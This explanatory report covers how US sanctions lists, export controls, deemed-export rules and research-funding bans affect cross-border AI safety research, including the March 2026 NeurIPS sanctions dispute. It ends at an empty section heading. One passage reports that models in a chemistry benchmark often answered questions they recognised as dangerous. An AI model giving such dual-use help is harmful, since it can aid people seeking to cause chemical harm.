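# How sanctions, export controls and visa rules affect international AI safety research

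## What AI safety researchers share across borders, and which rules can stop it

Technical AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Researchers in many countries do this work, often together. They write papers with foreign colleagues, test one another's AI models, and move between universities, companies and government institutes abroad. The laws that govern these exchanges mostly have other purposes. Governments can unintentionally stop a safety project when they use sanctions to punish hostile states and people, export controls to keep military technology from rivals, visa rules to decide who enters, or trade threats to win concessions.

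*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines technical AI safety as research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar subjects that makes AI systems safer or yields methods for governing them. Much of this work is testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. Its 600 chemistry questions have answers that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

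Other safety research concerns how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rated highly. This makes the model more useful as well as better behaved, so a government that helps a rival with the method may also improve the performance of the rival's models. Researchers also work on verification, or ways to check a developer's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model.

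### Papers, tests and people

Researchers in different countries who work on a problem together usually publish the result jointly. They share text, code and data, as well as drafts, failed experiments and advice before the paper appears. US and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American authors and remained so through 2022, the last complete year in their data. Most American safety papers, though, have no foreign author.

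In shared evaluation, several countries jointly test an AI model for safety, or one country tests another's model with its consent. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a typical exercise in which Singapore, Japan and Britain led a group of governments in testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, covers a later round that tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity problems.

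Cross-border testing involves sharing test questions, testing software and results, but the sensitive item is access to the model. An ordinary account is sometimes enough, but often not for serious national security testing. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, which may answer questions that the public version refuses. The test questions can be sensitive too. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that a good test depends on models never having seen it, which is a reason to keep the questions private. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from Canada's AI safety institute, which urges evaluators to publish their aims and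 methods but withhold chemical, biological and cyber test data.

Exchange of people covers students, visiting researchers, foreign hires and conference trips. It carries skills across borders, including skills that never get written down in papers, and leads to other forms of cooperation. *AI entanglements*, a study of European-Chinese AI work by the German research institute MERICS, found that most joint papers grew out of ties between individuals, with no formal partnership between their institutions. MERICS also suspected that many of the authors with European addresses were Chinese nationals studying or doing research in Europe. If so, refusing one visa may prevent several joint papers years later, an effect that counts of visa refusals would not show.

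Much official cooperation involves no such sharing. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where governments endorse a common goal and pursue it independently, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed in 2024, is an example of coordination, while an American-British model test is collaboration. Restrictions fall mainly on collaboration, because a minister can sign a statement without giving anyone access to a model.

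### The testing bodies and the companies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models, often before release, and develops ways to reduce the risks it finds. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) rates AISI highly but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, most of them American, and so to some extent on that of the US government. The US government had asked developers to keep unreleased models from AISI but has withdrawn that request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

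The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By late October 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents on its work with other countries use the older one. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for model testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and NIST had just announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report also found that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped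 publishing its research, so foreign researchers can't build on its new results.

The EU's main body is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike AISI, it has legal backing when it seeks access to a model. China has no single testing institute like Britain's. Several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 to represent them abroad. A think tank under the industry ministry has also published safety commitments that leading Chinese developers signed.

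Ten governments' institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Members do not always take part in the network's work. The AI Security Institute's list of participants in the joint test of AI agents includes every member except the United States. CAISI, the US institute, has still been active in the network, and hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 alongside a large AI conference (NIST, 2026).

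OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the US, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the strongest AI companies in China. The American firms mostly keep their best models closed and let outsiders use them only through the company's own service. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking skills about level with those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. British testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone in China, but they need an American company's permission to examine its unreleased models. Restrictions on access therefore do more to cut allies off from American models than to cut anyone off from Chinese ones.

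### Four instruments

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, organisations or countries. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions; the EU, Britain and China have their own. Typically the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, such as weapons proliferation or cyberattacks, and OFAC then lists those who meet the criteria in the president's order. Its best-known list is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. US persons may provide almost no goods or services to anyone on it. A few programmes, such as those on Iran and North Korea, restrict dealings with nearly a whole country.

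The penalties are heavy for a university. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) sets the maximum civil fine under the main sanctions statute at $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, according to Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce, and DOE* (2025). These limits still apply because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a new adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains. OFAC can fine people who broke the rules by accident. When someone voluntarily reports an ordinary violation, however, OFAC calculates the fine starting from half the value of the transaction, which is presumably small for an unpaid research project. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and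 a $1 million fine, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile.

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreign destinations or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American system for civilian and dual-use technology. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. Unlike the SDN list, it doesn't ban all dealings with those it names. Published research mostly falls outside the controls.

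Giving a foreign person inside the US access to controlled technology is a "deemed export", which US law treats as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. A June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models gave AI companies reason to study deemed exports.

BIS's *Penalties* gives a civil maximum of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, and the same criminal maximum as for sanctions. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which bars anyone from taking part with it in transactions covered by the export rules. For a laboratory that depends on foreign partners or equipment, this could be worse than a fine. The largest fines have gone to companies that sold hardware and software. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports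 $252 million for Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, and $95 million for the design-software firm Cadence. These cases are weak evidence of how BIS would treat a safety researcher, but university lawyers will have read about them. A predictable result is over-compliance, or refusing more than the law forbids out of caution or misunderstanding.

Visa rules determine which foreigners may enter a country, for how long and for what purpose. In the US, State Department consular officers issue or refuse visas, border officials make the final decision on entry, and the president can suspend entry for whole classes of people. An applicant's nationality, field of study or past ties to a military-linked university can lead to extra screening or a refusal. Britain requires many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to get a security clearance before they apply for a visa. The usual penalty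 is being kept out or delayed by months. There may be no offence or fine, and often there is no detailed explanation.

Trade coercion means using tariffs, market access, export licences or the threat of sanctions to make another government or company change its conduct. Presidents, trade ministries and, in the EU, the Commission use these tools. They do so for political reasons, so a researcher can't avoid trouble by reading the rules closely. The cost falls on a country's exporters or a company's sales. Cooperation on AI suffers when a government suspends talks in reply or makes access to models part of the bargain. The same chip licence can be an export control when its purpose is to slow a rival's military and later become coercion when officials offer it in exchange for something else.

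The table shows where each instrument can reach.

| Instrument | Joint research and publication | Shared evaluation | Exchange of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Direct, if a partner is on a list or in a heavily sanctioned country | Direct: testing for a listed body can be a banned service | Direct: so can training or employing its staff |
| Export controls | Direct for unpublished technology and code; published work mostly escapes | Direct: model access or technical details may need a licence | Direct, through deemed exports |
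| Visa rules | Indirect: co-authors can still write remotely | Indirect: remote tests continue, site visits and meetings may not | Direct |
| Trade coercion | Mostly indirect, through funding and official caution | Direct where a government can grant or block access | Indirect, when visas become a bargaining chip |

### Why governments restrict, and why researchers object

Evidence supports the worry about military use. MERICS counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with both European and Chinese authors. In 16,386 of them, or 44%, a Chinese author worked at an institution that the military controlled or had close ties to. In one of these papers, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich worked with a Chinese military university on extracting data from remote sensing images, a step towards automated targeting. But few of the papers are about safety,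 and an author's employer is a crude measure of danger, since MERICS also found plenty of medical and environmental work among the papers with such universities.

Governments also fear theft. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China replies that the US wants a monopoly, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues warn that in joint safety work, a partner might plant a hidden weakness in shared software, or a study of AI-driven cyberattacks might expose details of a country's own infrastructure. Restrictions are also useful in negotiations, which gives officials a reason to keep them even when their security value has faded.

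Researchers who want rivals to cooperate point out that an AI accident in one country can do damage in another. If a technique stops systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, Americans are safer when Chinese developers use it too. The US set a precedent in the early 1960s by sharing with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It gave up a little knowledge and lowered the chance of an accidental war. But the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and not every AI safety method can be shared so safely. How much a rival gains depends on the topic, so Bucknall and colleagues assess topics separately.

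Much also depends on whether restrictions stop knowledge from leaving. MERICS observes that blunt tools like export controls can achieve only so much, because Chinese researchers can read published foreign papers anyway. It adds that valuable knowledge may pass between partners while the research is under way. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the case for restriction is weakest for finished papers and strongest for close work on unreleased models, where safety testers most need access.

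Anthropic and OpenAI, the leading American AI companies, both limit access to their products in China and argue that the US must protect its lead, but both have also called for working with China on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this cooperation in a September 2026 essay that also defended American limits on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", according to ABC News. Amodei's position is consistent if the rules distinguish between selling chips and sharing safety tests, but a ban on all dealings with a named institution prohibits both.

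## Sanctions lists and blacklists: when a named institution becomes off limits

The US government keeps more than a dozen lists of foreign institutions it distrusts. News reports tend to call everyone on any of them "sanctioned", but the three lists that matter most to researchers have very different effects. A joint paper with an institution on the SDN list is probably illegal without a licence. It is usually legal with a university on the Entity List. It is also legal with one on the Pentagon research list, but the American author may lose a grant over it.

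### What each list forbids

The SDN list comes closest to a total ban. According to Harvard University's *Program and Events FAQ* (2025), it includes people and companies that are controlled by or act for targeted countries, along with terrorists, drug traffickers and others. OFAC freezes their assets, though it can allow exceptions case by case through specific licences. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, puts the number of Chinese entities on the list at about 873. The ban applies whatever the subject of the work and whoever pays for it. Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation* explains that OFAC's rules give examples of the services covered, including legal and educational work, but don't define them. A researcher therefore can't tell from the text alone whether commenting on a draft paper counts. OFAC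 also blocks any company that is at least half owned by SDNs, even if the company itself isn't on the list.

The Entity List is narrower, since it restricts only what people send to a listed institution. Shaw (2024), in *Collaborations with Institutions Active on Federal Restricted Party Lists*, warned Harvard's researchers that officials often start from a presumption of refusing licences to send controlled items. After BIS listed Tianjin University in December 2020, Georgia Tech's *Guidelines for Permissible & Prohibited Activities with Tianjin University* (2021) told staff to give their Chinese partners no gifts, not even lapel pins or pencils. Staff could accept items from Tianjin but not send them back, and they could still share public information and published course materials. The gift ban is probably a correct reading, because an Entity List entry can cover every item under the export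 rules, including ordinary American goods.

The Pentagon research list restricts funding. Universities call it the "1286 List" because Congress created it in section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019. *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, sets out the current ban. Since October 2025, the start of fiscal 2026, the department may not fund fundamental research (research intended for open publication) that involves collaborating with a listed institution or using its equipment. Congress wrote the ban into law in December 2024 and allowed waivers, according to *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024), a summary by AAU, an association of leading American universities. The list does not require anyone to get a licence, and an American researcher with no Pentagon money can write a paper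 with a listed university.

Universities sometimes confuse the lists that require licences with those that affect funding. Shaw's memo separates them, but Northwestern University's *Restricted Party/ Denied Entity FAQs* (2025) tells staff that they need a federal licence to share anything with an institution on the Pentagon research list. That is true only of institutions that are also on the Entity List. Many are, so the advice will often be right, but a researcher who follows it will also refuse lawful exchanges with the rest.

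A fourth list, kept by the Treasury, names companies that it ties to China's military-industrial complex, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. US persons may not buy or sell these companies' publicly traded shares, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains. The list has no bearing on research, but it causes much of the confusion because OFAC runs it alongside the SDN list and shows both in the same search tool.

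### Papers, reviews, workshops and code

Whether a researcher can work with a listed partner depends on the activity. For a joint paper with an Entity List university, the main concern is what the authors send each other before publication. Northwestern tells staff not to send such a partner equipment, technical data or unpublished data without a licence. It also advises staff who are already partway through a project not to remove a co-author's name as a fix, since that could breach research ethics and look like concealment. Northwestern says staff may generally do fundamental research with a visitor from the same university who is in the US on a valid visa, but the visitor can't send anything home.

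Official guidance on workshops with SDNs is rare, but a lawsuit over a conference in Beirut produced some. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American nonprofit, wanted to invite sanctioned people to speak there. OFAC refused in 2022, and the foundation sued with help from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, as the institute's *Knight Institute and Foundation for Global Political Exchange Settle Case* recounts. In November 2024 OFAC accepted that their speaking was not a prohibited service, under strict conditions: no payment, no travel or lodging, no training or help for the speakers, and no hosting on behalf of a sanctioned person. The decision concerned political dialogue, and OFAC added that future cases may also depend on whether the SDN trains or assists others at the event. A technical safety workshop, where people come to teach each other methods,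 therefore fits this guidance poorly.

Meetings with Entity List institutions are easier. Under *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, staff check whether a visitor or speaker would need access to controlled technology or would join a project that doesn't qualify as fundamental research. A talk on published results raises neither problem. Similarly, publicly released software is mostly outside the export rules, but sharing a private repository of test software may require a licence.

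| | SDN list | Entity List | Pentagon research list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Treasury (OFAC) | Commerce (BIS) | Defense Department |
| Who must comply | All US persons | Anyone sending items that fall under US export rules | Universities and researchers using Pentagon research money |
| What it forbids | Almost all goods, services and payments | Sending covered items without a licence | Spending that money on joint research or on listed institutions' equipment |
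| Joint paper | Probably illegal without a licence | Usually lawful if all shared material is fundamental research or already public | Lawful on other money, but may count against later grants |
| Peer review | Unsettled | Lawful | Lawful |
| Joint workshop | Doubtful if technical | Lawful for public material | Lawful on other money |
| Sharing code | Supplying it directly is probably illegal without a licence | Published code is mostly free to share; private code may need a licence | Lawful on other money |

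### NeurIPS, March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main venues for machine learning research, including safety research. A nonprofit foundation registered in California runs it. On 23 March 2026 the foundation released its handbook for authors and reviewers. According to the handbook, US law prohibited providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so NeurIPS could not accept their papers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool, which covers the securities list as well as the SDN list, so anyone who looked up Huawei would find it and conclude that its researchers couldn't submit.

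On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to serve as reviewers or as area chairs, who oversee the reviews for a group of papers. The next day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), China's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. NeurIPS posted a vague reply on X without apologizing, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore whom the rule didn't affect, also protested by announcing that she would not review for NeurIPS that year.

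CAST's *Statement* (2026), issued on Friday 27 March, ended applications for money to attend NeurIPS and redirected the funds to conferences in China, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. CAST also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements", the selected works by which Chinese applicants are judged, in applications for its projects. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards and narrowed the rule to the SDN list. In the apology, which remains on its page *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), NeurIPS admits that the linked tool covered far more than the law required and blames a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers.

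Chinese pressure probably explains the speed of the correction. NeurIPS depends on volunteer reviewers, of whom it had more than 20,000 in 2025, and a boycott would have meant losing the Chinese ones. It would also have removed a substantial share of the papers, though estimates of that share differ. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes 12% to 15% of accepted papers to mainland institutions, while an analysis by the tracking tool AI World, cited by The Wire China, estimated that China overtook the US in 2025. But the foundation dropped only restrictions that the law had never required, and it still refuses papers from SDNs.

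### How a conference came to ban more than the law did

NeurIPS's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A miscommunication could have made the policy too lenient or too cautious, but mistakes about sanctions are usually too cautious. OFAC can fine even accidental violations, so a lawyer who wrongly clears a submission exposes the foundation to a penalty, while wrongly barring one does it no harm until somebody protests. NeurIPS also received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, so linking to a single search tool must have looked much more practical than asking what each list means for each author.

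Others made the same mistake that week. Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own story put Huawei, SMIC and the AI company SenseTime on the SDN list. A news flash from Yicai Global (2026) called the list in question the "entity list". If business news outlets confuse the lists, a professor with a paper deadline will probably drop a Chinese co-author rather than work out which list applies.

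The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. A later version of the handbook, from NeurIPS (2026), still labels its link "U.S. State Department Guidelines". An author who wanted a licence would therefore apply to the wrong department, which keeps its own list of people barred from the arms trade. The rule also excludes anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to be affiliated with an SDN, even if they are not on the list themselves. The organisers decide how close a tie must be, so someone with a part-time post at a blocked institute could not predict whether they would be excluded.

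Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, asked in The Transmitter whether the organisers had sought an exemption from OFAC. Asking would have taken little effort, and a favourable answer would have helped other conferences too. Sanctions law applies to the American foundation wherever it holds its meetings, so moving the conference out of the US, as some researchers suggested, would not have helped. The 2026 conference was already going to Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Only a foundation registered elsewhere could avoid the restrictions, and its American reviewers would still be bound by them as US persons.

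The IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes journals and runs conferences, had earlier faced a similar dispute. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, according to Berkeley Lab's *Huawei Communication*, and the IEEE responded by barring Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. The China Computer Federation protested then too. The IEEE lifted the ban after the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules did not prohibit peer review. In both cases, an American organisation restricted more than it had to and then backed down under Chinese pressure.

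The IEEE's retreat had a firmer legal basis, though, because the responsible department had settled the question, whereas NeurIPS corrected itself on its own reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that no court has ruled on whether peer review is a service under sanctions law. In 2004 OFAC dropped an objection to editing papers from embargoed countries, but that dispute concerned whole countries rather than named SDNs. Chinese researchers know that NeurIPS might have to change its rule again if OFAC took a stricter view.

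### What the apology did not repair

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its measures in place after the apology. The measures were narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), for example, reported that CAST would no longer recognise the papers. CAST's own text concerns applications for CAST-funded projects, and CAST still recognises the papers' academic influence if a Chinese national society evaluates them fairly. But over-compliance can happen on the Chinese side too, because a young researcher deciding where to send a paper has to guess how a hiring committee will read the statement, and the safe guess is that NeurIPS now counts for less.

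One Chinese scientist, a former area chair, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in several countries and faced different risks. Chinese science bodies, including CAST, had approached the organisers of domestic AI conferences about becoming more competitive. A new conference that gains its own reviewers and prestige will continue even though the NeurIPS foundation has fixed the link.

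This evidence comes from a few people, some of them anonymous, within weeks of the dispute, so it can't show how many stayed away. The break was not complete, since NeurIPS's list of organisers for 2026 still includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a chair for the evaluations and datasets track from the Chinese company Ant Group. The episode's biggest effect was probably on trust. Even after an apology, Chinese researchers now know that a conference could exclude them overnight by mistake.

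American researchers hold back as well. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Nobody has banned such talks. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had complained years earlier that the lack of clear federal guidance on research with China was disrupting academic decisions. The University of California's guidance on Huawei went beyond the research exemption and recommended extra precautions in case people at a research exchange accidentally disclosed technical information that the exemption doesn't cover. Each precaution is easy to defend on its own, but together they can have the same effect as an official ban.

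### Two safety partners on the Entity List

Some of China's most active participants in international AI safety are on American blacklists. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu AI, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, to the Entity List, saying its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Eight months earlier Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, in which developers promised to assess severe risks from their models and publish plans for managing them. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories.

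In March 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, to its Entity List, citing military uses of its work. A year earlier, the academy had helped host a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The academy rejected the American case against it.

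The listings don't cancel Zhipu's safety commitments or forbid American scientists from attending another dialogue. Americans can also download and test Zhipu's open-weight models, since the Entity List restricts what goes to the company, not what comes from it. But if an American laboratory finds that a GLM model gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen, it may need a licence to send Zhipu the technical details privately, as a responsible tester would prefer, and BIS tends to refuse such licences. Publishing the finding needs no licence, so the export rules favour publication even though it tells everyone about the flaw.

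Under the affiliates rule that BIS issued in September 2025, a company at least half owned by listed entities faces the same licence requirement as its owners, even if it isn't on the list itself. OFAC has long treated companies owned by SDNs this way. The rule means that researchers have to check who owns a partner as well as whether the partner is listed, and ownership is hard to trace for Chinese start-ups partly owned by universities and state funds. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule applies again unless BIS has extended the suspension.

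### The Pentagon's July 2026 update

On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon published a new version of its research list, with 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Of these, 88 are Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The additions include three large civilian universities, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong. They also include four institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026) names. Earlier versions focused on military academies and universities close to the defence industry.

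The US government argues that China's civilian universities also serve its military. The Department of War said it had confirmed activities at the listed institutions that make the misuse of US-funded research more likely. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, reported that a national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's school of materials science had worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, while keeping research ties with American universities. Fudan signed a cooperation agreement in July 2025 with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company that BIS put on the Entity List two months later for seeking American parts to support China's military. Some Academy of Sciences institutes have closer ties to the military. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, links one to military satellites and another to the army's high-altitude balloons.

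China's commerce ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security and turning scientific cooperation into a weapon. It called the charges "baseless smearing" and promised to take necessary measures, according to The Standard's *China says it will defend its research institutions after US sanctions list*. Calling the US list a "sanctions list", as the headline does, is a common mistake.

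The hypersonics laboratory is a fair reason for concern, and the ministry's reply doesn't address it. But the laboratory is in a school of materials science, and the listing covers all of Shanghai Jiao Tong, including computer scientists who have nothing to do with missiles. The Pentagon sometimes lists more narrowly, naming only one defence laboratory at each of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Central South University and Shenzhen University. Tsinghua University as a whole is not listed, but its Center for International Security and Strategy is. The centre does policy work and has for years held unofficial talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Listing it may keep Pentagon-funded scholars away from one of the few places where Chinese and American experts discuss military AI.

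The wording of an entry can also cause confusion. The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences reads "and select affiliates" and then names ten bodies, though the academy has many more institutes. USC recorded the four new institutes by name, while the University of Illinois told its staff that the academy itself was a new addition. A researcher with a co-author at an unnamed institute could therefore get different answers from the two universities about whether that institute is listed.

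### What a listing does to American grants

The funding ban is only part of the risk for an American professor. The Pentagon warns that working with an individual affiliated with a listed institution may hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal funding, which includes far more than Pentagon grants. The University of Illinois advised extreme caution even about informal collaboration. Northwestern reports that the Army rejected three of its proposals, apparently because of co-authorship, although the Pentagon's stated position was that co-authorship alone should not disqualify a proposal. Northwestern appealed. Three rejections at one university are little evidence of the general rate, but they may make its grant officers more cautious.

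The pressure has since grown. The Department of War ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties with listed institutions and report by 31 August 2026. To stay eligible for federal research money, they had to adopt plans that included ending "problematic partnerships". These universities have little reason to defend a safety project that involves Fudan and brings in no money.

The Pentagon has also begun to merge the lists. In 2025, its matrix for judging the risk of a grant used four: its own research list, its separate list of Chinese military companies, the Entity List and OFAC's sanctions lists. The 2026 version uses 13, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, and universities may not use Pentagon money for fundamental research with anyone on them. Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for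 Fundamental Research* dates the change to 9 March 2026 and says it takes effect within 60 days. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy are therefore off limits to Pentagon-funded researchers, although export law would still allow a joint paper. Alibaba and the search company Baidu, which the Pentagon added to its list of military companies in June, are also off limits.

A bill in Congress would apply much the same rule to all federal research money. Representative John Moolenaar introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) on 19 May, and the House sent it to its science committee. It would bar anyone from using a federal grant to collaborate with an institution on any of 14 named lists, or on other lists that the president or certain cabinet members choose. The ban would also cover individuals associated with those institutions. The bill defines collaboration to include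 co-authorship, data sharing and the joint supervision of students. One of the 14 is the securities list that caused problems for NeurIPS. That list bans buying Huawei's shares, although Huawei has none for sale. Under the bill, it would also prevent researchers from using federal grants to write papers with Huawei's researchers.

The ban would apply only to work under a federal award, so a privately funded safety project could continue. Agencies could also waive it case by case, for example when the collaboration is essential to a clearly defined scientific or national security purpose and there is no reasonable alternative. A joint study of how to keep AI systems under human control might well qualify. But the head of the agency would have to approve the waiver personally and, within 30 days, give Congress the name of the person or institution that received it, so few researchers would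 want to be the first to seek one.

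## Deemed exports: when a foreign colleague's access counts as an export

Unlike the blacklists, which name institutions, the deemed-export rule applies to individual foreign nationals, including those who are on no list, work for an American laboratory and never leave the United States. If a colleague shows them controlled technology, US law treats the technology as exported to their home country. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have had to follow the rule for decades. AI companies learned how broadly it could apply on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own employees, use its two newest models.

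### How the rule works

An employer first has to determine whether BIS controls the information. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and releasing it may require a licence if it is on the Commerce Control List, the bureau's list of sensitive items. Instructions for producing certain dangerous pathogens are on the list. Published work and most research intended for publication are exempt, but a company's confidential work on an unreleased model usually doesn't qualify for either exemption.

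AI models' place on the list is uncertain. Cremean observed in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that the US had aimed most of its AI controls at hardware and had written its few software controls narrowly. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. The Trump administration doesn't enforce that rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

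The next step is to check whether the recipient is a foreign person. A Chinese engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person but would not with a green card, regardless of job or family ties in China. Employers face this question before the person arrives, because the petition for some work visas requires them to certify whether the job will need an export licence, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains.

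The technology must also be "released". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or when someone shares it with them in speech or writing. Looking at a colleague's screen can be enough. The rule also covers source code, the text that programmers write, but BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code, the version that a computer runs.

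That exclusion matters because someone who types questions into a model sees neither its source code nor its weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that using a model is therefore not a release. A user might imitate the model by training another one on its answers, but this is similar to working backwards from object code to source code, and BIS doesn't treat sharing object code as a deemed export.

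BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. In its own example, BIS treats an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain as British, even during a stay in the US. An employer needs a licence to share technology with someone if sending it to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence would require one and no exception applies. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the American security law journal Just Security.

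The rule is much stricter for researchers employed by an institution on the Entity List. BIS guidance from before 2013 applies the stricter rule to people on sabbatical from such an institution, but only the ordinary rules to people who have left it. A visiting researcher still employed by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, would need a licence for any technology under the export rules, even kinds that an American could otherwise send to China freely.

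### One test, three colleagues

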